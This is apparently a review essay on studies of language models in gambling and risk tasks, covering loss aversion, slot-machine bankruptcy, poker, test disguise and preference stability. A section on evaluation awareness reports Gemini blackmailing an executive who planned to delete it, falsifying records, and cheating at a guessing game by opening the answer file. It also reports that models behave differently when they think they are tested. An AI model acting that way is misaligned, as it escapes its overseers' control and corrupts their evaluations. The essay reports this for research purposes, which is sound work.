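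GPT-4.1 gambled more often than the earlier models, at a rate close to the 55% expected from a player who maximizes expected value. The fitted risk-aversion parameter did not differ significantly between the models, but loss aversion fell from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1.

A player that maximized expected value exactly would have a loss aversion of 1. GPT-4.1's was 0.57, so it gave losses less weight than gains of the same size. If, apart from this weighting, it valued each point equally, it would accept an even chance of winning 40 points or losing 54, although that gamble loses 7 points on average. Such choices might not show up in the overall gambling rate. The expected-value player gambles in 65% of trials that mix gains and losses, 75% of gain trials and 25% of loss trials, which averages 55%. A player with rates of 90%, 60% and 15% would have the same average.

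The estimate of 0.57 is uncertain too. The fitting procedure allowed no value below 0.5, so the estimates for many of GPT-4.1's 30 sessions were probably at or near that limit. It is safer to conclude that loss aversion largely disappeared than that GPT-4.1 gave losses about half the weight of gains.

The models reported being happier after gains than after losses, as people did, and the effect of unexpectedly good or bad outcomes on their ratings did not differ significantly from the effect in people. These ratings don't establish that losing points feels to the models the way it feels to people. If it did for GPT-4.1, we might expect its choices to show more loss aversion. The study suggests that newer training methods reward mathematically correct answers because human raters find them helpful. This is plausible, but the study compared finished models and did not test any training method.

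In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) directly tested the effect of training, using six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fitted many *utility functions* to the models' choices between two lotteries. A utility function is a formula for how much a player values each possible payoff. They then checked how well the best formula predicted new choices, where guessing would be right half the time.

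The best formula predicted Llama-3.1-8B's choices with 70% accuracy before instruction tuning and 94% after it. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 75% to 83%. For a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was only 60%, so a fitted risk profile means little for that model.

This seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were the most predictable. The choice of lotteries may explain part of the difference. Some of the pairs that Wang and colleagues used had two options with the same expected value, so a model that compares expected values had no reason to prefer either and could choose unpredictably. Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models often got stuck and gave no final answer, which may be a problem specific to small models.

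The team then trained the models to imitate players whose risk preferences ranged from strongly cautious to strongly risk-seeking. With the better of two training methods, the models matched the target player's choices between new pairs of lotteries 85 to 98% of the time. Putting up to 40 examples of the target player's choices in the prompt did not help.

Training can give a model a risk preference that carries over to new lotteries. Models trained to be risk-seeking with lotteries also gave riskier answers to a questionnaire's financial questions, but the effect was weaker on questions about health, ethics, recreation and social life.

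### A preference, or just a sum?

A risk-neutral player neither seeks nor avoids spread in outcomes. Her choices between options with different expected values don't distinguish her from a player with a weak risk preference or a program that compares expected values. In all three pairs in the study by Ge and colleagues, the options had different expected values. The results show that strong reasoning models usually choose the option with the higher expected value, but not what those models would do if the expected values were equal.

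There is still a good argument for treating expected-value choice as a preference. The prompts in that study had the models choose an option without telling them to maximize anything, and the reasoning models still chose by expected value, even when the order changed and when gains became losses. For someone who only wants to predict choices between simple gambles, it may not matter whether the cause is a preference or a calculation.

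The evidence favours the view that models are calculating an answer rather than showing indifference to risk. Mathematical training moves models towards expected value, which makes sense if they treat a gamble as a problem with a right answer. The St. Petersburg results also support this view. Most models bid the expected value in versions of the game where it was finite, but offered a small, conventional amount for the original game, where it is infinite. A player who was indifferent to spread would have offered a huge amount.

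"Risk-neutral" therefore fairly describes how a model chooses when the odds are stated and the arithmetic is easy, but it poorly predicts what the model will do elsewhere. This difference will matter more if newer models continue to move towards risk neutrality. In the eight-round example, a model that compares only averages will choose the 95% bet without weighing a 1.7% chance of 20,906 points against ending with 14 points or fewer about nine times in ten.

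## Do models chase losses when they set their own stakes?

*Loss chasing* means raising the stake after a loss, usually to win the money back. Some language models go bankrupt far more often when they choose their own stakes in a losing game, but the evidence suggests this is mostly because they keep playing. There is much less direct evidence that they chase losses.

A player who loses $10, then bets $20 and loses, then bets $40 is chasing her losses. One who bets $70 every round is taking a large risk without chasing, and one who bets $10 a round until her money runs out is failing to stop. All three can go bankrupt, so a bankruptcy rate doesn't show which behavior led to the bankruptcies.

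Measuring each stake as a share of the balance can also mislead. A player who bets $20 out of $100 and loses has $80 left. If she bets $20 again, her stake rises from 20% to 25% of her balance, although she is betting the same amount.

### A slot machine that returns 90 cents on the dollar

The main evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, a study from the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea. Its slot machine has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so each dollar bet loses ten cents on average:

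0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1

Each model started with $100 and could bet or stop in every round. A risk-neutral player would stop before the first bet. In half the games the stake was always $10, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 up to its whole balance. The prompts combined five optional additions, such as an instruction to set a target or a hint about hidden patterns, in all 32 possible ways. Each model played 1,600 games under each betting rule.

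| Model | Bankrupt with $10 stakes (%) | Bankrupt with own stakes (%) | Average own stake ($) | Average rounds with own stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 21.3 | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 | 20.5 | 17.6 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 72.3 | 20.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 5.4 | 23.8 | 7.7 |

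All six are smaller models from 2024 and 2025. The study leaves frontier-scale models to future work, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

The fixed stakes help explain the near-zero rates in the second column. A player betting $10 a round needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and no model averaged more than about nine rounds with fixed stakes. A model that sets its own stakes can lose everything in one bet. Gemini did this on its first bet in 320 of its 769 bankrupt games, so it had no earlier loss to chase in those games.

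The study's first version combined three measures into an "Irrationality Index": how aggressively a model bet, how much it chased losses, and how often it made extreme bets. A model that bets everything in the first round scores high on two of these without chasing losses. The current version reports them separately, which is an improvement, but its loss-chasing measure can still rise just because the balance has fallen. When Llama set its own stakes, the share of its balance that it bet tended to grow from round to round, with an average correlation of 0.44. The correlation was still 0.11 when every stake was $10 and chasing was impossible.

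### Large bets, or one bet too many?

To make the comparison fairer, the team set the fixed stake equal to the largest stake a model could choose for itself. With both at $70 and all five additions in the prompt, Gemini played every game under both rules. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with the fixed stake and 62% when it chose its own stakes, even though the stakes it chose were smaller, averaging $48 compared with $65. It also played about twice as many rounds when it chose its own stakes.

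An experiment with Llama shows more precisely what made the difference:

| Betting rule | Average stake ($) | Bet again after first loss (%) | Average rounds | Bankrupt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 67.8 | 18 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Chosen once, up to $70 | 36.6 | 45 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Chosen every round, up to $70 | 30.9 | 100 | 15.9 | 85 |
| Chosen every round, up to $100 | 31.1 | 100 | 15.1 | 80 |

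Choosing a stake once barely changed the bankruptcy rate. When Llama could change its stake every round, it always bet again after its first loss, and the bankruptcy rate rose to 85%. The study concludes that betting again after a loss, rather than betting large amounts, causes the bankruptcies.

One plausible reason is that a smaller bet makes it easier to continue. After losing $70, a player with a fixed stake has $30 left and must risk all of it or quit. A player who sets her own stake can bet $5 and keep playing.

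These averages don't rule out loss chasing, because Llama could have raised its stakes after losses and lowered them after wins. Other researchers could test this directly by using the team's released game records to compare the dollar amounts staked before and after each loss. The study describes some of the four commercial models as raising their stakes after wins and others as persisting whatever happened, neither of which is loss chasing.

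Some games do look like chasing. In one, GPT-4o-mini bet its remaining $80 in round 6 and wrote that a win could recover some of its losses. The team searched all the replies for phrases about recovering losses and found that five of the six models used them more when they chose their own stakes. But this search doesn't distinguish proposals to chase losses from arguments against it. In one of the study's examples of "loss recovery", GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to raise its bet, then warns that doing so could use up its money.

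### How a target can raise the stakes

A target can make loss chasing a sensible plan, because the bet needed to reach it in one win grows as losses add up. Suppose a player with $100 wants to reach $200 on this machine with one win. Each dollar bet earns a net $2 if it wins, so she needs to bet $50. If she has already lost $20, she needs another $120 and has to bet $60.

One prompt addition told the models to set a target and base their decisions on it. The team also tested this instruction in its investment task, with the safe exit and three losing bets. With it, the bankruptcy rate doubled from about 24% to 48% across the four commercial models, but rose only from 9% to 11% across the two open-weight ones, which could be chance. The models often raised their targets during play.

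The investment results for the GPT models may be unreliable because many replies ran out of space before giving a final decision. In those cases, the program recorded the last option mentioned. In their complete replies, the GPT models chose the riskiest option 5 to 26% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 36 to 64% in the main results. Claude and Gemini gave complete replies and still went bankrupt more often with a target, so the overall effect is probably real.

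On the slot machine, bankruptcy also rose with the number of prompt additions, from 11.5% with none to 59% with all five in four models that chose their own stakes. The rates in the first table therefore depend heavily on prompts that encouraged gambling, although some models went bankrupt without them.

### GPT-4.1 as a rich, middle-income or poor person

Goals are even harder to separate from preferences when the prompt also tells the model who to be. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. A win on any machine paid double the stake. The chance of winning was 50% on one machine and 35% on another. On the third, it started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. The model didn't know these odds. It could play up to 50 rounds and choose its own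 bets.

| Persona | Starting balance ($) | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds | Average bet ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | 9.64 |
| Middle-income | 500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | 22.48 |
| Poor | 50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | 6.74 |

The rich persona placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions. Its average bet is so low because the averages count the round in which a player stopped as a bet of zero. At least half of the poor persona's sessions ran to the 50-round limit, and its average bet was about 13% of its starting balance.

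Dubedy argues that GPT-4.1 reproduced *prospect theory* without instruction. In this theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when ahead of it and seek risk when behind it. But the prompts told the rich persona to avoid risk and the poor one to take it, so following instructions would produce the same ranking. The poor persona also hadn't lost anything when it started with $50. It was behind only if the model assumed that a poor person should have more.

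Dubedy acknowledges that the prompts set different goals, but replies that they didn't specify details such as how long to play or which emotions to report. This is true, but the model could have filled in those details from common ideas about rich and poor people. Dubedy also considers this explanation, calling it "stereotype completion", and says it is hard to distinguish from a learned version of prospect theory using the data.

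The study therefore measures how GPT-4.1 plays a character with a stated goal. It has no condition without a persona, so it doesn't show how the model would otherwise play. Swapping the personas' goals would help separate the effect of the goal from the effect of wealth. If a rich persona told to take calculated risks played for 37 rounds, the goal would explain the result better than the wealth.

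The poor persona kept playing, but its bets stayed about the same after wins and losses. The middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and $25 after losses, the opposite of loss chasing. On the third machine, raising the stake after several losses would have been a good strategy, because the chance of winning reaches 55% after three losses in a row.

### Poker with rising forced bets

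In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, all with the same prompt and no persona or risk goal. Six copies of one model played Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player has two private cards. Two players make forced bets, called *blinds*, at the start of each hand, and the others can fold without betting. The team measured how often a model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised the bet before the first shared cards appeared.

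Each player started with 1,000 chips. The big blind was 10 chips at first, then 50, 100 and 200 in later conditions, with 30 sets of 100 hands at each level. The table shows the average change from one level to the next.

| Model | Hands entered (points per level) | Hands raised (points per level) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 |
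| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.26 | −0.12 |

Five of the six models entered fewer hands as the blinds rose, but they adjusted in different ways. GPT-5.4 was the boldest at the lowest blinds, entering about 45% of hands and raising in about 21%. By the highest blinds, its fitted entry rate had fallen by about 7 percentage points and its fitted raise rate by about 11, so it still entered many hands but raised only about half as often.

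A single average would have hidden this and grouped Gemini and Qwen together as cautious players, since both entered roughly a fifth of hands at the lowest level. Only Qwen became more cautious as the cost rose. A player can enter a fifth of hands because she weighs the cost each time, or because she always plays the best fifth of her cards. Changing the cost helps separate these two players, because only the first has a reason to respond.

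However, a model that responds to higher blinds isn't always being cautious. Higher blinds also make the pot larger, and they leave each player's 1,000 chips worth only five times the larger blind, down from 100 times, which changes good strategy. Rong and colleagues note that a model that doesn't adjust may be well calibrated or may be ignoring the risk. Comparing the changes with a benchmark of good play could help settle the question, but they don't do this.

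The team also gave one player only 500 or 100 chips while the others kept 1,000. Most models then entered fewer hands, whereas a player trying to catch up might have entered more. But the team had assigned the smaller stack, and the prompt described only the current hand, so the model had no record of losses to chase. The prompt also said that no real money was involved.

### Does "gambling addiction" fit?

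The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists nine signs of gambling disorder and requires at least four within a year, along with distress or impairment. The slot-machine results loosely resemble only two of them, chasing losses and failing to stop. In the manual, chasing means returning another day to get even, but each model began every game with no memory of the last. Failing to stop means having repeatedly tried to cut down or quit, and the study doesn't show any model trying to.

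Most of the other signs don't apply to a model playing separate games. It has no job or relationship to lose through gambling and no family to borrow from. The game records can't show restlessness when it stops or a need for larger bets to feel the same excitement. There is also no good evidence that distress drives it to gamble, since inducing anger had no reliable average effect on models playing the Iowa task. The current version of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* uses "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour, which is easier to defend than the "addiction" in its title.

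Targets in the prompt explain some of that behaviour, and failure to calculate or use the expected value may explain more. When the team told models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best, the bankruptcy rate with self-chosen stakes fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma. Llama's rate fell from 82% to 47%, so it often kept playing even after being told that stopping was best. The instruction gave both the expected outcome and the best action, so the rates could have fallen because the models had better information or because they did as they were told.

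Imitation is harder to test, because the models' training data probably includes many stories about gamblers who raise their bets and lose everything. The team put an example game in the prompt, with either cautious or escalating bets. Gemini went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. The examples had no clear effect on the other models. A mistake in the examples made the escalating bets look somewhat more profitable than they should have, so Gemini's response may not be pure imitation.

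The study's first version claimed that models had "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level". It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, and reported 441 patterns in Llama that affected stopping or bankruptcy. The current version is more cautious. It reports that a combination of such patterns predicted risky betting, but adding that combination to the model's activity didn't change its bets.

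A different method did change the models' bets. The team compared each model's internal activity before unusually large and unusually small bets, then removed the difference. Gemma's average bet fell from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21% to 16%. This is good evidence that the activity helps set the bet's size, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is an addiction. If a program calculated its bets with a formula, changing a number in the formula could also change their size.

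## What changes when the model recognises the test?

A language model that recognises a gambling task may play better, more cautiously or more recklessly, depending on what it takes the task to be. Recent models can often tell tests from real use. But no published study seems to have measured both whether a model recognised a gambling task and how it then chose, so nobody knows how much recognition has affected the results so far.

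### Knowing the answer, suspecting a test, or playing along

*Task recognition* means that the model identifies the experiment. The Iowa Gambling Task was published in 1994, and many articles about it explain that decks C and D are the good ones, so the training data of large models almost certainly includes this answer. A model that recalls it could favour C and D without learning anything from losses.

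The model could also recall how people play. If it treats the task as imitating a participant, it might make choices that look just like learning, drawing from decks A and B for a while and then switching because healthy adults did so in the original experiment.

*Evaluation awareness* means that the model infers it is being tested, whether or not it knows the test. This inference may change what the model considers a good performance, although it doesn't reveal which deck is good. If the model thinks someone is measuring its ability, it will probably try to maximise points, which in the Cambridge task means betting 95%. If it thinks someone is checking whether it gambles responsibly, it may bet 5% or refuse to play.

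A model may also infer that the stakes are fictional and that losing has no real consequences. We would then expect it to play more boldly, with bigger bets, more rounds on a losing slot machine, and more exploratory draws from deck B.

### How well do models spot a test?

The best-known study is *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

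Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall at recognising tests, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where people scored 0.996. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and people scored 0.81. The human scores are rough because they come from only two people.

All nine models also classified transcripts as tests too often. This doesn't lower their scores, which depend only on how each model ranks the transcripts. A model's claim to have noticed a test is therefore weak evidence by itself, since the model might have made the same claim about a real conversation.

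Newer models are somewhat better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored higher than the same company's older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 this time, so the scores depend on the transcripts and questions as well as the model.

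How test-like a real conversation seems to a model depends partly on which model wrote the replies. In one experiment, this explained about 11% of the variation. Every model rated the conversations with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic.

*EvalDetectBench* treats these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. But gambling tasks are probably easier to spot than the average transcript, because few real users ask a chatbot to open one of four boxes 80 times for points.

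Models also seem to use different clues as they get larger. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open models with up to about 14 billion parameters to explain their answers. In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons were about formatting or artificial-looking details. In the larger models, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering a known test or working out what the prompt was for. The reasons the models gave may not be what drove their answers.

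### When Gemini thinks it is solving a puzzle

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave Gemini three kinds of scenario in which it could act unethically, for example by falsifying patient records to pass an audit or blackmailing an executive who was about to delete it. A second model read Gemini's reasoning and judged whether Gemini had recognised that the situation was contrived. When Gemini clearly had, it acted unethically almost as often as it did overall.

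Averaging obscured two opposite effects. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it interpreted the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

In one scenario, Gemini had 15 tries to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, and the program gave the wrong hint 30% of the time. The prompt prohibited cheating, but Gemini often opened the file containing the answer or found another way around the game. An agent with similar access to an Iowa game could look up the next card, so researchers should block access to the deck file.

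The team acknowledges that its results don't show that Gemini misbehaved *because* it saw a puzzle. Gemini might have described the scenario that way when it was already inclined to make the unethical choice. There is better causal evidence for other models. *EvalDetectBench* cites experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness changed safety-related behaviour. Google DeepMind cites evidence that reducing the evaluation awareness one Claude Opus model expressed made it misbehave more often, the opposite of what the puzzle explanation would predict for Gemini.

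Placing a large bet with pretend points isn't unethical, so these findings may not carry over to gambling tasks. But they are a reason not to assume that recognising a test makes every model more cautious. A model that bets 95% in a game might bet less with someone's real savings, while one that suspects a safety test might bet only 5% when it would otherwise bet more.

### Hiding the Iowa Gambling Task

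Researchers who worry about recall usually disguise the task. Each common change deals with only part of the problem:

| Change | What it blocks | What the model can still recognise |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | Reciting "C and D" | Four options, the story and the payoffs |
| New story | Matching the published wording | Four options, the payoffs and any instructions kept from the original |
| New payoffs | Recalling exact amounts or the order of cards | Two high-paying decks that lose and two low-paying decks that win |
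| Counterbalancing | Scoring well by always favouring one label or position | The whole task, after a few draws |

Zhang and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with random three-letter strings, and rotated them so that each deck appeared under each label equally often. This prevents a model from picking the good decks by name. But the task still has four options, two of which pay more than the others, and that is a strong clue for a model trained on text about the task.

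The treasure-chest game by Li, Zhang and colleagues disguises the task more thoroughly, with a new story, new payoffs and a rotating order of options, but it still has four options and a loan of 2,000. Its hint about bad chests is also very close to a line that Overman and Pierce quote from the standard instructions, "you will win if you stay away from the worse decks".

Removing the hint would hide the task better but could also make it harder. Overman and Pierce cite an earlier study in which people did significantly better with the hint than without it. If a model's score fell after researchers removed the hint, they couldn't tell whether the hint had helped the model recognise the experiment or had just given it useful advice. They would need to give people the version without the hint too.

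New amounts can also keep the proportions of the original. *The influence of social feedback on reward learning* describes a version for people with decks labelled D, F, J and K. Its equivalent of deck B pays 8 to 12 yuan a card, on average a tenth of the original $100, and has one loss of 125 yuan in every ten cards, a tenth of the original loss. A model could recognise these proportions without having seen the exact numbers.

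*Reflection-Bench* relies on adjustable settings, on the argument that a model that has memorised the format can't know the settings in use. Its harder version of the Iowa game doubles the chance of a loss from decks B and D. On a single draw, this makes B even worse and leaves C and D as the better decks, so a memorised answer about which decks are good is still correct.

The study also offers a check for leaked test data. It found that Centaur, a model trained further on people's results in cognitive tests, did no better than the Llama model it was built from. This is only weak evidence against recall, because Llama's training data may already have included the Iowa task, and data from people who often choose deck B wouldn't necessarily train a model to avoid it.

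Even rewording that directly targets test-like language doesn't always stop models from calling a prompt a test. Singh and Chaudhary took 200 prompts that models confidently called tests and had another model rewrite them to sound more like real use. On average, the models stopped calling 48% of them tests. The figure rose to about 70% when the researchers also altered the models' internal activity, which outsiders can't do with most commercial models. These rates measure only what the models called the prompts, so they don't show whether behaviour on the original task would have changed.

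### Avoiding deck B before it loses

Since no disguise is complete, researchers also need to check the model's choices for signs of recall, such as a preference for decks C and D before any loss has appeared.

Suppose a model has opened each of four boxes once and received 100, 100, 50 and 50 points, with no penalties. Nothing in these results favours the boxes that paid 50. A player guided by the results would return to a box that paid 100, and one still exploring might choose any of the four. If the model next picks a 50-point box in 30 of 40 runs, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a player choosing evenly between the two kinds of box would pick a 50-point box at least 30 times in only about one in 900 such experiments.

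This works only after the model has seen some payoffs. If the labels are shuffled, even a model that knows the answer to the Iowa Gambling Task can't tell which box is deck C before opening any. A preference on the first draw therefore points to label or position bias. The researcher also has to keep penalties out of the first few cards of every deck, because a single early loss would give the model a reason to switch even if it hadn't recognised the test.

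The results from Li, Zhang and colleagues are some evidence against immediate recall. Lines fitted to each model's choices show the share of good choices rising by about 37 to 81 percentage points over the game. A model that had identified the decks after four or five draws and knew the answer would have had little room to improve that much.

However, a model could have produced the same rise by recognising the task halfway through or by imitating the published human results. The team's released data could show what each model chose before its first penalty.

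### A game where the high-paying decks are better

A stronger test makes the remembered answer wrong. The researcher keeps the familiar rewards of 100 and 50 but changes the penalties so that the high-paying decks are also better in the long run. Here is one way to do it:

| Deck | Paid per card | Penalties in ten cards | Original net after ten cards | Reversed net after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
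| A | 100 | five, of 150 | −250 | +250 |
| B | 100 | one, of 750 | −250 | +250 |
| C | 50 | five, of 150 | +250 | −250 |
| D | 50 | one, of 750 | +250 | −250 |

A model that learns from results should move to A and B, while one that recites the known answer should stay with C and D. A model that acts out the published human results should start with A and B and then leave them, even though they are winning. (This is not the reversed version that Bechara and colleagues gave their patients.)

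With these payoffs, a dislike of risk can't justify choosing the low-paying decks. B and D carry the same penalty equally often, so their outcomes have the same spread, and B pays 50 more on every card. The same is true of A and C. If the better deck had larger losses, a player might avoid it for that reason alone.

The model should play both the original and the reversed game. A model that always picks the largest reward would do well in the reversed game without learning anything, but it would do badly in the original. Only a model that responds to the results should do well in both.

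A model that chooses well in the reversed game may still have recognised the task. It could have recalled the answer to the Iowa Gambling Task, then switched to choosing by results when the payoffs didn't match. The reversed game therefore detects a model that follows the remembered answer regardless of the payoffs, but it can't show how much memory helped a more adaptable model in the original game.

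The double-choice game in *Reflection-Bench* offers a similar test, because its second-chance rule makes B the best deck to open with. A model that consistently avoided opening with B, even after many rounds, might be following the standard answer, or it might have failed to work out how to use the second chance.

### Is the model remembering, or just suspicious?

A cautious model can behave like one that remembers the answer to the Iowa task. Large early wins often come with a catch, so even a player who has never heard of the task might distrust a chest that pays twice as much as the others. The hint about bad chests makes this distrust more reasonable. Evaluation awareness does too, because the high-paying chests are an obvious place for a model that suspects a trap to look for it. Such a model would prefer C and D before any loss, and might also avoid A and B in the reversed game.

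Waiting for the model to learn isn't enough. If it never opens the high-paying boxes, it never finds out that they are good. The researcher can solve this by having the program make the first 40 draws, ten from each deck, and then letting the model choose. By then it has seen every deck's full set of ten cards, and the different kinds of player should separate:

| Player | Choices before any loss | Choices in the reversed game after 40 forced draws |
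|---|---|---|
| Learns from results | High-paying decks, or a mixture | High-paying decks |
| Cautious, but learns from results | Low-paying decks | High-paying decks |
| Recites the known answer | Low-paying decks | Low-paying decks |

A model that still prefers the low-paying decks may have added up the results wrongly. To check, the researcher can use the same pattern of gains and losses in a game that looks nothing like the Iowa task, with two options, no loan, no hint and different amounts in the same proportions. A model that adds badly should make the same mistake there, and an unusually suspicious one should still distrust the larger rewards. If the model chooses well in the unfamiliar game but badly in the familiar one, the most likely explanation is that it is recalling the Iowa task.

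### Why not just ask the model?

Models can recognise an experiment without behaving as its human participants did. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) had models take part in classic studies and then asked them to identify each study. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to give back. Two models identified this study most of the time, but neither reproduced how people had behaved in it. In a study by Knobe, GPT-OSS-120b reproduced the human result without recognising the study.

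Asking the model before the game whether it recognises the test may remind it of the experiment and change how it plays. Asking afterwards avoids that, but the question still suggests that there is something to recognise.

A third option is to test recognition in a separate conversation, as *CogGym* (2026) did for 175 experiments from 59 papers. It asked models to give each paper's title, authors and year from memory, along with their confidence. The separate conversation doesn't affect the game, and these details are much harder to guess than the answer to a yes-or-no question. But a model that can recognise the study when asked may not have done so while playing.

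Small changes in the question can also produce opposite answers. When *EvalDetectBench* asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two sets of tests, the model identified at most 5% of them as tests, but it identified more than 89% when asked about their origin. No one has checked whether models answer such questions honestly. A researcher should at least include some newly invented games, to see how often the model claims to recognise something it can't have seen.

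Researchers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, which avoids suggesting to the model that it is being tested. If the words "Iowa Gambling Task" appear before a choice, the model has clearly recognised the task, although it might have made the same choice anyway. If the reasoning doesn't mention the task, that is much weaker evidence that the model didn't recognise it. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one set of tests, while models without a reasoning step did so less than 1% of the time. *EvalDetectBench* points out that those models didn't obviously behave as if they were unaware. The explanations a model does give can also mislead, as Dubedy found that GPT-4.1's account of its own gambling did not reliably show what drove it.

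It may be more useful to control recognition than to ask the model about it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested classic psychological effects in textbook form and with invented content, and varied whether the prompt named the experiment. One effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and another appeared either way. A third also appeared only with the name but was stronger with invented content, which is hard to explain as word-for-word recall of the textbook version.

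The same design would suit the Iowa task. Each model would play the original and reversed games, with and without the task's name in the prompt. If the name made a model avoid the high-paying decks even when they were better, recall would be a likely cause. The word "gambling" might have the same effect by making the model cautious, so some runs should use the name of a different gambling experiment in which the high-paying option isn't worse in the long run.

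## How can a stable preference be told from an artefact of the test?

A choice pattern is good evidence of a preference if it stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new wording, and shifts with changes that should, such as a better payoff. On simple gambles with stated odds, several models from 2026 are almost perfectly stable when the wording changes, probably because they calculate the expected value. Some choose differently when the sums are large or the gamble comes with a realistic story.

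### Five other explanations for a choice

Suppose a model turns down a sure 9 tokens for an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. It may not mind spread in outcomes, but there are at least five other explanations, and each has its own test:

| Explanation | How to test it | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Position habit | Swap the order of the options | The model keeps choosing the same position |
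| Wording | Rewrite the prompt but keep the gamble | The choice changes with the phrasing |
| Sampling noise | Repeat the same prompt many times | The model often takes the sure amount instead |
| Role play | Change the character, or who receives the payoff | The choice follows the character |
| Expected-value arithmetic | Make the sum harder, or give both options the same expected value | The choice becomes less consistent |

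In a well-known task the model may also be recalling the published answer, which a game with reversed payoffs can detect.

Researchers should first change one thing at a time. If they swap the order of the options and rewrite the prompt together, they can't tell which change altered the choice. They also need some runs that vary two things together, because some effects appear only in combination. For example, a model may favour an option because of its position only when it has to answer with a single letter.

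Repeating a prompt measures *sampling stability*, which is how consistent a measured preference is when the prompt stays the same. Rewording the prompt or swapping the order of the options measures *perturbation stability*, which is how consistent the preference is when irrelevant details change. A model that always picks the first option has sampling stability but not perturbation stability, because it gives the same answer on every repeat but switches when the order is swapped.

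### Twenty tokens or a sure amount

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has measured both kinds of stability in recent models. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount was a whole number from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model faced every amount 50 times for each version of the prompt, a total of 550 choices per version. They fitted a curve to those choices to find the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the model would take either option half the time.

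The team then varied how it asked the question. It swapped the order of the options, changed the answer format, and showed the eleven sure amounts either together or one at a time. For the older models, it also compared answers with and without written reasoning.

Two larger sets of changes altered the text itself. The structural versions reword or reformat the prompt, for example by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times", putting the options in a table, or imitating a lawyer, a game-show host or a film-noir narrator. The study reports 37 of these, but the levels listed in its appendix add up to 31, including the base prompt. The semantic versions, of which there are 31 counting the base prompt, add a sentence or short passage. Some additions are irrelevant, such as a note that it is Tuesday or a paragraph about igneous rocks. Others mention that most people choose the certain amount,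 that a poker group will see the answer, or that the question is part of an AI safety evaluation.

Some of these changes are relevant to a reasonable player. Two of the structural versions state that the model's goal is to maximise its tokens, which is an instruction to choose by expected value. In one semantic version, the tokens can be converted into computing credits. A model that changed its choice in these versions might be responding to relevant details in the prompt, so researchers should examine individual versions as well as the overall spread.

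### Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four

The table shows results for four current models, in tokens. The first row is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same. The other rows give the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents across versions. Lower numbers mean more stability.

| What changes | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
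|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Structural wording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic additions | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
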